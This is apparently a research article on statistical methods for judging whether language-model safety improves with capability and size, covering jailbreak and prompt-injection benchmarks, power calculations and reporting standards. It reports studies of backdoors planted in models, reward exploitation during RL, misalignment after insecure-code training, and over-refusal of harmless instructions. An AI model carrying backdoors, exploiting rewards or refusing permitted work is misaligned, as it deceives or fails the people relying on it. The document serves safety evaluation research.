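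Removing one group from the same ten models can change a correlation considerably. Choi and colleagues also measured cultural sensitivity, meaning how often a model detects that a request would break a local taboo. Models that resisted jailbreaks tended to detect more taboos, with a correlation of −0.74 between attack success and cultural sensitivity (p = 0.014). Three of the ten are open models, two of which failed on almost everything. Among the seven closed models, the correlation shrinks to −0.27. Seven models are too few to show that the relation disappears among closed models, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.85 to +0.61, which includes the original −0.74.

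### Weak models that look safe

Panels with many developers usually cover a wide range of ability, which makes slopes more precise but also brings in models too weak to carry out harmful tasks. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models in the common panel but was also among the weakest on GPQA, so its score may partly reflect a lack of ability.

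Malformed answers cause a similar problem. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid answer on only 116 of 300 items. Its robustness is 32% if only valid answers count, 12% if every invalid answer counts as a successful attack, and 74% if every invalid answer counts as safe. More capable models tended to give more valid answers (correlation +0.55), so how invalid answers are counted can change the slope of the trend as well as the scores.

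Choi and colleagues measured this kind of false safety. Besides the ten leading models, they tested 27 models built for particular countries, and separated refusals from replies that were irrelevant or incoherent. Jailbreaks succeeded only 8.0% of the time against CroissantLLM, a small French model, a rate close to Claude's. But 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent, and only 29.1% were proper refusals. Jailbreaks succeeded less than 35% of the time against seven of the 27 models, and four of those seven gave more irrelevant replies than refusals. If researchers include models like these and count every harmless reply as safe, safety will seem to decline as models become competent enough to answer.

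The scoring rule can also create the opposite impression. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. It gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π / (1 + π). On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

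On the same verdicts, MMLU scores had a correlation of +0.76 with F1, +0.71 with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on unsafe and harmless records) and +0.16 with specificity (the accuracy on harmless records). More capable models were better at catching unsafe records but hardly better at recognizing harmless ones. A study that reported F1 would therefore find that safety rises strongly with capability, much as *Safetywashing* found for many earlier benchmarks, while a study that reported specificity would find almost no relationship.

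### Larger panels that find trends

Clear trends do appear in much larger sets of models. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated hospital robot. The models received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another patient's medicine. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. The failure rate averaged 54.4% and ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%.

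Newer models failed less often. The rank correlation between release date and failure rate was −0.61, with a 95% interval from about −0.74 to −0.44 if the models are independent. The correlation was weaker within each type of model, at −0.40 among the 26 proprietary models and −0.46 among the 46 open ones. Proprietary models had a median failure rate of 23.7%, against 72.8% for open models. This gap probably explains part of the overall correlation, because proprietary models make up more of the recent releases.

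Nakao and Takemoto also fitted a mixed-effects regression to 45 open models from four families. This method lets each family have its own general level of failure. With size held constant, a release date one standard deviation later lowered the failure rate by 13.0 points (interval 8.5 to 17.6). With release date held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in size, on a logarithmic scale, lowered it by 10.5 points (interval 5.5 to 15.4).

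They then repeated the analysis with all 12,150 individual responses, allowing for similarity among responses from the same model. The estimates were four to five standard errors from zero, about the same as in the analysis of 45 averages, as expected because the extra responses add no models.

Some of the 45 models are closely related, however. The whole panel includes 14 medical models, made by further training Llama, Qwen or Gemma models, and their general-purpose counterparts. A family's general level does not capture the closer resemblance between a model and a version of it with extra training. The regression also showed no remaining differences between families after accounting for size and date, but Nakao and Takemoto call this only suggestive because there were just four families.

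The trend is therefore good evidence that open models improved on this test between early 2024 and April 2026. It is weaker evidence about frontier models. Many of the open models are small, the smallest having 0.6 billion parameters, and a small model can improve a great deal by learning to refuse obviously harmful requests. That improvement doesn't show what the strongest models will do. Nakao and Takemoto also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, but people often use frontier models with it on. Finally, newer models have both greater capability and newer safety training, and the panel cannot separate the effects of the two.

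The 26 proprietary models, which come from three developers, are the study's closest equivalent to a panel of frontier models. Their correlation of −0.40 has a p-value of 0.041 and an interval from about −0.68 to −0.02. It depends heavily on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest and least safe of the 26, with a failure rate of 93.3%. Leaving that model out would weaken the correlation to about −0.33 and raise the p-value to about 0.11.

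Across all 72 models, the failure rate on harmful instructions was almost unrelated to the refusal rate on harmless ones. But among the seven Claude models, those that failed less often on harmful instructions refused harmless ones more often (rank correlation −0.89), and the seven Gemini models showed a similar pattern (−0.82). Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of the harmless instructions. Part of these two families' progress on harmful instructions may be a general shift towards caution.

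Safety awareness also improved, though only slightly, across 18 open models tested on embodied planning, in which a model plans the actions of a robot or another physical agent. The slope for safety awareness was 0.17 of the slope for planning ability, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.34. The interval excludes zero, so safety awareness did improve, and it excludes 1, so it improved more slowly than planning. Eighteen models were enough to show this difference in pace because the two slopes are so far apart. But proprietary models were far safer than open ones in the hospital-robot study, so this ratio, measured only on open models, may not hold for frontier systems.

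## Experiments that vary model size and hold training fixed

In a panel of models from many developers, size varies along with data and safety training, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers can avoid much of this problem with a size series, which is several sizes of one model family built by one developer from similar data. They give every size the same test or the same extra training. Only open models allow this, and they are smaller and weaker than the frontier models that most safety claims are about.

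### What a size series controls

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of size in two model families. Pythia has ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public text. Qwen2.5 has seven models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and is far more capable, but its developer has not released the training data. The Qwen2.5 models also differ from one another in architecture and training settings, so comparisons between them isolate the effect of size less well.

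Howe and colleagues first attacked text classifiers they had trained without any safety training. Attacks on film-review classifiers succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another that had only a fiftieth as many parameters. When the team tested Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training, robustness rose steadily with size. Size may therefore matter mainly because it affects how well a model learns from safety training. To test that, researchers have to apply the safety training themselves.

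Even a well-controlled series usually has only one pretraining run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports ten training runs for each of five small Pythia models. Two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy, both at the largest of the five sizes. If one run in 25 were an outlier at every size, a series with one run at each of eight sizes would contain at least one outlier about 28% of the time. This is a rough guide, because the runs were judged on accuracy, not safety.

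Identical training can also suit some model sizes better than others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested many random training settings at each size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Using the same settings at every size is therefore more likely to put the small models at a disadvantage, which would make increasing model size look more helpful than it is. The paper studied pretraining, and safety training may behave differently.

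For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, which gave them more control than the other studies discussed here. Risky answers related to capability and influence became more likely with scale, but adversarial risks did not. However, these models had no safety training, and the largest training run used only 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Training Qwen2.5 72B took almost 80,000 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

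### Size trends that point in different directions

Canale sorted published size trends into seven categories, including jailbreaks, sycophancy and deception. In five of the seven, he found some results that get worse with size and others that get better. Most comparisons cover only two to five model sizes, so some of the disagreement could be chance. Real differences between risks probably explain part of it too. He cites Hong and Quan's (2026) work on Qwen2.5 models that process images. Between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

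More recent results also conflict. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found that larger models were safer on average in all five model series (sign test, p = 0.06). *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that larger models were more vulnerable to attack in most open model families.

The same models can show opposite trends on different tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes 11 models trained by reinforcement learning in three simulated settings that they could exploit in harmful ways. Larger models exploited the therapy setting less (rank correlation −0.84) but exploited the settings about advice on actions and political questions more (+0.81 and +0.72). All three correlations are significant, so a researcher who ran only one of these tests could have reported a clear trend in either direction.

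The effect of model size can also depend on the difficulty of the questions within one test. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of a model's error that varies from one attempt to the next, as opposed to the same mistake repeated. Among Qwen3 models, that share fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. The slope for the whole test would therefore depend on its mix of easy and hard questions.

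### Safety effort as a power of size

Canale measures something other than a failure rate. For each risk, he fixes a target, such as at most 10% false answers, and asks how much effort a given training method needs to bring a model of size N to that target. He assumes that this effort follows

B(N) = a × N^α,

where a is a constant and the exponent α determines how fast effort grows with size. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope α.

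He compares the effort with a budget that grows in proportion to size N, so the share of the budget that safety takes is proportional to N^(α − 1). That share rises with size if the exponent α is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

| Exponent | Effort for a model ten times larger | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | a tenth |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 0.4 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
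| 1.2 | 16 times | 1.6 times |

If the exponent is below 1, safety takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to model size, even if the absolute amount rises. Above 1, the share grows until the developer has to relax the target, find a better method or stop scaling. If the developer increases data in proportion to parameters, however, training compute grows with the square of model size, so the threshold for a fixed share of that compute would be 2.

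Canale adds a margin of 0.1 on each side of the threshold and bases the verdict on the whole confidence interval:

- "Scaling helps" if the interval lies entirely below 0.9.
- "Keeps pace" if it lies entirely between 0.9 and 1.1.
- "Alignment debt" if it lies entirely above 1.1.
- "Undetermined" in every other case.

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals to allow for testing several risks at once. Under this rule, a wide interval around 1 counts as undetermined, not as keeping pace. The full protocol also requires the same verdict from two measures of effort and from both a fixed evaluator and one that grows with the model. Neither of Canale's studies meets those requirements.

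### How precisely each size must be measured

A "keeps pace" verdict needs a half-width of 0.1 or less. For m sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over R factors of ten, the 95% half-width is

t × σ / √Sxx, with Sxx = (R × ln 10)² × m(m + 1) / [12(m − 1)].

This is the usual slope formula, with σ the scatter of the logarithm of effort around the line. For five sizes over a hundredfold range, R is 2, Sxx is 21.2 × 30/48 = 13.3, and t is 3.182. The half-width is 3.182σ / 3.64, or 0.87σ. A half-width of 0.1 requires a σ of about 0.11, which means knowing the effort at each size to within about 11%.

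Seven sizes over the same range give a half-width of 0.63σ and allow an error of about 16%. These requirements are hard to meet. In Canale's first study σ was 0.59, so a typical run missed the line by a factor of 1.8. With that much scatter, five sizes would give a half-width of about 0.5, so an estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with anything from no growth in effort to growth in proportion to size.

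### Pythia classifiers under attack

The first study, which Canale registered before looking at any outcome, reanalyses data from Howe and colleagues. They had trained eight Pythia classifiers, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, to resist an attack that appends ten carefully chosen tokens to a text. In each round they attacked 200 examples, then trained the model on a mix of clean and attacked text. Canale counted the compute used until attacks on the spam classifier succeeded at most 10% of the time at two checkpoints in a row, with accuracy on normal text nearly unchanged.

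All 16 runs, two per size, reached the target. The exponent is 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The compute needed to reach the target fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The wider interval used for the verdict is 0.30 to 0.89, so the result counts as "scaling helps" by 0.01.

That margin depends on treating the 16 runs as separate data points, although they come from only eight sizes. If all the scatter came from differences between sizes, so that a second run at the same size added no information, the 95% interval would widen to roughly 0.3 to 0.9 and the verdict would become "undetermined". Canale gets that verdict when he uses only one run per size, with exponents of 0.65 and 0.55. The estimate itself is fairly stable, staying between 0.55 and 0.66 when any one size is left out.

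Training was not quite fixed either. To spend similar compute at every size, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. This probably raised the compute needed to attack the small models and so lowered the exponent. The four smallest models were trained the same way, but the interval around their exponent of 0.25 runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

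The result was also "scaling helps" on two of three other classification tasks, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.40, and was undetermined on the third. None of the models reached the target when they trained against a weaker attack that uses random tokens, so an exponent depends on the training method as well as the risk.

### Four corrections to Qwen2.5

For the second study, also registered in advance, Canale did the training himself. He froze each model's own weights and trained a small set of added weights, using the same recipe at every size. For three of the risks, he used seven Qwen2.5 models without chat training, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. He trained with three seeds at each size except 72 billion, where he used one.

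Sycophancy here means choosing the answer that matches a view the user has just stated. Truthfulness is measured by the rate of false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Stated dispositions are a model's answers to questions about seeking power or wealth, surviving, and accepting correction. The fourth risk was a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Canale planted backdoors in five chat models of up to 14 billion parameters, with one seed per model.

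| Risk | Target rate | Exponent | Interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | scaling helps |
| Stated dispositions | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% | none | none | undetermined |

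Each training example takes compute in proportion to model size, so an exponent of 1 means that models of every size need the same number of examples. Larger models needed fewer examples to correct false answers and risky dispositions.

Much of the advantage for truthfulness comes from the models' different rates of false answers before any correction. These fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, which was already close to the 10% target. Canale therefore also tried setting each model's target at half its starting rate. The exponent rose from 0.09 (measured in a comparable way) to 0.57 (interval 0.10 to 1.00), and the verdict became "undetermined". The exponent for dispositions hardly changed under the same check.

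The sycophancy results show how much one run at the end of a series can affect the fitted trend. The only registered run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, which gave a local slope of 4.1 between 32 and 72 billion. Canale then added two more seeds, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples. The overall exponent fell to 0.83, still undetermined, and the apparent jump in the number of examples needed disappeared. The 2,000 sycophancy test items also come from only 55 distinct questions, and allowing for that widens the original interval to 0.30 to 1.49.

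The untrained models' sycophancy rose from 61% to 96% with size, but larger models did not clearly need more examples to correct it. A plot of failure rates would show safety getting worse, while the effort needed to fix the problem grew no faster than model size, as far as these data show, so neither measure can replace the other.

Canale repeated two of the analyses on five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponent was −0.53 for truthfulness (interval −1.33 to 0.00) and 0.30 for dispositions (−0.43 to 0.82), so both verdicts held. The truthfulness verdict also held without the smallest model and with the relative target. Without the smallest model, the dispositions exponent rose to 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20), so that verdict did not hold. The smallest model never reached the target because it lost general ability during the correction.

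### Whether small models understate the problem

Canale proves that fits to small models underestimate the exponent for larger ones, assuming the risk is a mixture of failures that grow at different rates. For example, a risk might have two components, A with an exponent of 0.5 and B with an exponent of 1.5 (both numbers are invented).

| Parameters | Effort on A | Effort on B | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
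| 1 billion | 90 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10 billion | 285 | 316 | 1.03 |
| 100 billion | 900 | 10,000 | 1.42 |

The local exponent is the average of the two exponents, weighted by each component's share of the effort, so it rises as B's share grows. A line through the first two sizes has a slope of 0.78 and predicts an effort of about 3,600 at 100 billion parameters, where the true effort is 10,900.

The argument is valid if every component follows a power law with a fixed exponent at all sizes, and if the efforts are additive. Canale's own data cast doubt on the second condition, at least between risks, because correcting one risk can evidently also partly correct another. Training for truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14.

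His measurements bend upwards, as the argument predicts. The curvature is significant for dispositions (p = 0.003), but the evidence is weaker for truthfulness (p = 0.02, not significant after correction for multiple tests) and for the Pythia classifiers (p = 0.06). At 72 billion parameters, the local slope of the curved fits is 1.15 for truthfulness (interval 0.04 to 2.34) and 0.99 for dispositions (0.63 to 1.33). Both risks count as "scaling helps" over the whole range, but at the largest sizes effort may be growing as fast as the model.

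A mixture could bend the curve this way, but so could unusual difficulty in correcting the smallest models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost general ability while being corrected and met its targets in only one of six runs. Leaving out the small models gives mixed results. For truthfulness, the exponent rises from −0.05 to 0.18 when the fit starts at 3 billion parameters and to 0.63 when it starts at 7 billion. For dispositions, it rises from 0.48 to 0.71 and then falls to 0.59.

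In some other size comparisons, extrapolating from small models would have underestimated or overestimated the effect of size. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 13 models received the same training on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave far beyond coding. The resulting misbehavior was close to zero in the smallest models and correlated with size at 0.67, mainly because of models above 200 billion parameters. A trend fitted to the small models would have missed this increase. However, two of the three largest effects came from versions of the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so the evidence for a trend among the largest models is weaker than the total of 13 suggests. In *aiXamine* (2026), safety scores rose almost linearly up to about 4 billion parameters, after which size alone added little. A line fitted to those small models would have predicted far too much improvement in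 larger ones.

Extrapolation is risky even when the curve has the right shape. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same kind of scaling law to separate samples of 128 training runs at four small sizes. The fits agreed well near the data, but sampling error alone made them differ widely at larger sizes.

### The distance to frontier assistants

Canale makes no claim about which regime current frontier models are in, and greater precision would not let him make one. His largest model has 72 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. Many recent frontier open models activate only a small part of their parameters for each token, so it is unclear whether total or active parameters should go on the horizontal axis. The three risks he corrected in the Qwen2.5 base models were measured by a choice between two answers, so part of the correction may be an adjustment to that format. Nobody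 has shown that the correction carries over to an agent working on a long task.

He counts only the compute used for training. This leaves out evaluation, which took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion or more parameters, and the work of discovering the failures. If failures become harder to find as models grow, the total effort could rise faster than the measured exponent suggests. Attackers can also affect how much effort is needed. Howe and colleagues found that when attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker gained at every model size they studied, although the advantage shrank in larger models.

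Developers also change their methods between generations. The exponent for one recipe predicts the result of applying that recipe to a larger model, which is useful for planning but gives little information about a successor with new safety training. Some behaviours may not appear in small models at all, in which case the small models in a size series would provide no data on how those behaviours change with size.

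The planted backdoor is the closest of Canale's tests to a failure that developers do not know about. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Canale had put it in weights that the safety training could counteract but not edit, which may have made it unusually persistent. Most of the runs without the trigger never reached the target, so he could not estimate an exponent for a backdoor whose trigger the defender does not know.

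## Sample sizes and reporting that a trend claim would need

Most of these studies tested the models that were available and calculated the smallest trend their panel could detect only afterwards, if at all. A team can do that calculation before running any prompts.

### How many models

The earlier six-model example has 100 prompts per model and a total scatter of about 8.9 points around the line. The interval for the slope extends 5.9 points per unit of capability on either side of the estimate. If the true failure rate falls by 3 points per unit, or 15 points from the weakest model to the strongest, the team would detect the fall only 19% of the time.

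For m models spaced evenly over a capability range of R units,

Sxx = R² × m(m + 1) / [12(m − 1)],

and the half-width is t × s / √Sxx, as before. With 18 models over the same five units, Sxx is 41.9, the standard error is 8.9 / 6.47 = 1.38, and multiplying by a t of 2.120 gives 2.9. This is the smallest panel with a half-width under 3.

If the confidence interval's half-width is slightly smaller than the true slope, the team has about an even chance of detecting the slope, because about half of all estimates are closer to zero than the true slope is. The team needs 34 models for 80% power.

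| Models | 95% half-width (points per unit) | Power to detect a fall of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.9 | 19% |
| 12 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 18 | 2.9 | 53% |
| 24 | 2.5 | 66% |
| 34 | 2.1 | 80% |

The power column comes from the noncentral t distribution, which allows for the team having to estimate the scatter. A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. If D is the total change expected across the panel, 80% power takes about

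m = 94 × (s / D)²

models. Here that is 94 × (8.9 / 15)², or 33. The shortcut comes out one or two models too low in small panels.

A wider range of capability helps a great deal, because D grows with the range.

| Capability range (units) | Total fall (points) | Models for a half-width under 3 | Models for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 18 | 34 |
| 7.5 | 22.5 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 30 | 6 | 10 |

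This reduction in sample size depends on the trend staying linear and the scatter staying the same over the wider range. Neither is safe to assume if the extra range comes from old models with different safety training. Choosing models only at the two ends of the range also reduces the number needed. Seven weak and seven strong models, with the two groups five units apart, give the same 80% power as 34 evenly spaced models, but without models in the middle, researchers can't tell whether the trend bends.

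Scatter between models affects the required sample size far more than the number of prompts does. Unlimited prompts would reduce the number of models needed from 34 to about 27. With 25 points of scatter instead of 8, as in the mixed panels that Wang and colleagues tested, detecting the same slope would take about 270 models.

### A design procedure

Before testing, the team should write down which models the claim is about, how it will measure capability and safety, and the smallest change that would matter. In the example, the team might choose 3 points per unit because a 15-point difference would affect a decision to release a model. If the team chooses the number after seeing the results, it can easily pick one that the data support.

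The team then runs a pilot. Six models each answer 50 prompts, in three wordings with two runs per wording, which gives 1,800 responses. Two graders judge every response, giving 3,600 verdicts. People should also label some responses from every model. For the slope, the team needs to know how much the effect of each source of error differs between models.

| Largest source of error in the pilot | What reduces it |
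|---|---|
| Model scatter | more models, or a wider range of capability |
| Prompt-sampling error | more prompts, from more scenarios |
| Run-to-run noise | more runs, or more prompts |
| Wordings that affect models differently | more wordings |
| Graders that are stricter with some models | human labels for each model |

A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate of the scatter. If the estimate is 8.9 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 5 to 26. A cautious team would plan for scatter of about 14 points, which the true value is 80% likely to fall below, and would then need about 80 models rather than 34.

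When more models are available, the best number of prompts for each depends on costs. Suppose that adding a model costs as much as C responses, counting access, set-up and human labels. For a fixed budget, the slope is most precise with

N = √C × (standard deviation of one response / model scatter)

prompts per model. At a 20% failure rate, a single pass-or-fail response has a standard deviation of 40 points. With a model scatter of 8, N is 5√C, so the team should use 50 prompts per model if a model costs as much as 100 responses, and 100 prompts if it costs as much as 400. Once the team runs out of models, the remaining money should go to whichever other source is largest. Messing's projections show how quickly the returns from extra wordings, graders and repeats shrink.

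The analysis should then treat the model as the unit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) handles repeated training seeds in a similar way. Each setting had 64 runs, with eight training seeds for each of eight data draws, and the intervals were calculated from the averages for the eight draws. Treating all 64 runs as independent would have made the intervals a median of 2.1 times narrower.

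A team with many models can resample whole models, or whole developers if models from the same developer resemble each other. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that resamples whole clusters this way and also calculates power. But resampling works badly in very small panels. With six models, resampling the distances from the line gives an interval roughly 40% narrower than the t formula does, so the formula or a permutation test is the better choice.

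To claim that there is no trend, a team needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every slope large enough to matter. With a margin of 3 points per unit, the whole 90% confidence interval for the slope must lie between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Canale's "keeps pace" verdict uses the same principle.

In the six-model example, the half-width of the 90% interval is typically 4.6, so even an estimated slope of exactly zero would usually fail the test for flatness. If the true slope is zero, it takes about 36 models to pass the test 80% of the time. Showing that safety is flat is therefore about as hard as showing that it changes.

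### What multilevel models add

Government institutes in the United States and Britain have both recommended multilevel models for AI tests. A multilevel model estimates the individual scores and the spread between them together. In a safety trend, it would treat each model's true failure rate as its position on the line plus a deviation, and estimate how large the deviations usually are. Each estimate then moves part of the way from the measured rate towards the line, which statisticians call partial pooling or shrinkage. The weight on the model's own measured rate is

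w = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where τ is the model scatter and SE is the standard error of that rate.

Suppose a model's measured rate is 10 points above the line and τ is 8. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 4 and w is 0.8, so the estimate is 8 points above the line. With 25 prompts, w is 0.5 and the estimate is 5 points above. When a model has less data, its estimate depends more on data from the other models, which helps when a team could afford only a few runs of an expensive model.

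*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three capability benchmarks and found that multilevel statistical models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions.

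Multilevel models also separate the sources of variance, which is the purpose of a pilot study. Some of the tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. According to NIST, results on the tables varied more from question to question, while results on the fallacies varied more between attempts at the same question. Adding new questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more for the tables, and repeating runs would help relatively more for the fallacies. But both of NIST's measures describe one model at a time, so they don't show whether results from the tested models extend to the next one, as a safety trend requires.

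The British framework is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible before the test, and updates it with the data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present it in *HiBayES* as suited to evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The AI Security Institute noted when announcing it that a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

In one example, Luettgau and colleagues estimated the overall performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 1,257 coding responses, 47% of them correct, and 6,768 reasoning responses, 84% correct. A plain average over all responses would be about 78%, because there are about five times as many reasoning responses. Their multilevel model put overall performance midway between the coding and reasoning scores. If a safety test has far more prompts about one hazard than another, a plain average will likewise mostly reflect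 the hazard with more prompts.

Another example comes from GAIA, a 165-task test of AI agents, on which four models produced 11,650 results. On most tasks the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time, so the researchers let each task have its own success rate. This fitted the data much better. The same kind of statistical model would suit safety tests, where a few prompts often cause most of the failures.

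The framework's strength with little data concerns responses, not models. Its three examples cover one, two and four models. With so few, the data contain little information about the spread between models, and the prior has to supply it. In the six-model example, fixing the model scatter in advance gives these half-widths:

| Model scatter assumed (points) | 95% half-width of the slope (points per unit) |
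|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 7.7 |

A real prior would allow a range of values, and the data would make some more probable than others. But six models are too few to distinguish well between 8 and 16, so much of the difference would remain.

Luettgau and colleagues compared two models using a prior that puts 95% of the probability on a spread below 0.2 in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Around a failure rate of 20%, that is about 3 percentage points. The 8 points of scatter in the six-model example correspond to a spread of 0.5, and the probability of a spread that large under this prior is less than one in a million. The prior did little harm in their example, where each benchmark had hundreds or thousands of questions, and their priors for the agent test were five to ten times wider. In a small safety panel, however, the same prior could make a slope look far too certain.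 Luettgau and colleagues recommend first simulating data from the prior to check whether they look realistic, which would expose the problem here.

The prior on the slope can also determine the result. Suppose the estimated slope is −5 points per unit. Under a sceptical prior, slopes are typically within 2 points of zero, and under a loose prior, within 10. For simplicity, the scatter is treated as known in the table.

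| Models | Prior on the slope | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | sceptical | −2.3 | −5.2 to 0.5 |
| 6 | loose | −4.8 | −8.9 to −0.7 |
| 34 | sceptical | −3.9 | −5.7 to −2.2 |
| 34 | loose | −4.9 | −7.0 to −2.9 |

With six models, the choice of prior determines whether the interval includes zero, while with 34 it changes the size of the estimate but not the conclusion. The sceptical prior helps in small panels because it counteracts the exaggeration that Gelman and Carlin describe. Arawjo accepts that Bayesian methods are more principled for small studies, although he built his own software on conventional ones. A team with few models should report the slope under at least two priors, alongside the ordinary interval.

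The HiBayES paper recommends counting two models as equivalent if the narrower of their two intervals lies inside the wider one, which is risky for safety claims. Suppose one model fails 200 of 1,000 prompts, with an interval of about 18% to 23%, and another fails 3 of 10, with an interval of about 11% to 61%. The models count as equivalent under this rule, though the second might fail more than twice as often. Requiring the interval for the difference between their failure rates to fall within a stated margin avoids this, because that interval would be much too wide here.

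### What studies report now

Few benchmark papers report enough to apply any of these methods. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. Some gave confidence intervals, but they typically reported failure rates without them, and few teams had repeated their runs or varied their prompts.

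An older and broader review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), examined 445 language model benchmarks published up to 2024, mostly not about safety. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, this does not make all the reported differences noise, but many strong claims lack the analysis they need.

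*MetaDefense* (2025), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, gives three reasons for not repeating its experiments: the improvements are large, repeats would be expensive, and not repeating them is "standard in the LLM community". A large effect needs fewer repeats, but without any, a reader can't tell how large it is compared with the noise.

Some researchers leave out error bars on principle. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, reports exact rates for a fixed set of 684 safety-critical moments. It also describes relations across its eight models without testing them, which is consistent as long as nobody generalises the results to other models. For example, it reports a correlation of 0.24 between general capability and a measure of safety. If that were used as an estimate for other models, its 95% confidence interval would run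 from about −0.56 to +0.81.

Published results often omit basic settings too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, and 96.5% of the records lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. A trend line based on published scores can therefore reflect differences between laboratories' methods as well as between models.

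Developers' reports vary in the details they include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the documents for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological misuse. Each gave useful details that the others left out, and all three had gaps. Anthropic's more recent system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives margins of error for only some of its child-safety results.

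*How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?* (2026) shows that good reporting needs little space. It tested 15 models on editing a pay stub, using three wordings and usually ten trials of each wording per model. One chart gives all 45 rates with their intervals and numbers of trials. Even when all ten trials have the same outcome, the interval is 28 percentage points wide. The paper also states that its models were selected rather than randomly sampled, and that the intervals don't account for any similarity between models from the same provider.

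### A reporting list

A claim about a safety trend should come with the following information:

- The number of models and developers, how the team chose the models, and which ones it left out.
- The capability measure and its error.
- The number of prompts and of separate scenarios, and how the team wrote or collected them.
- The number of runs and wordings, with the temperature, system prompt and reasoning setting for each model.
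- The graders, with their sensitivity and specificity for weaker and stronger models separately.
- The slope with an interval that treats models as the unit, and the smallest slope that the panel could have detected with 80% power.
- The slope after leaving out each model, and each developer, in turn.
- The result for every prompt, model, run and grader, with the responses themselves where they are safe to publish.

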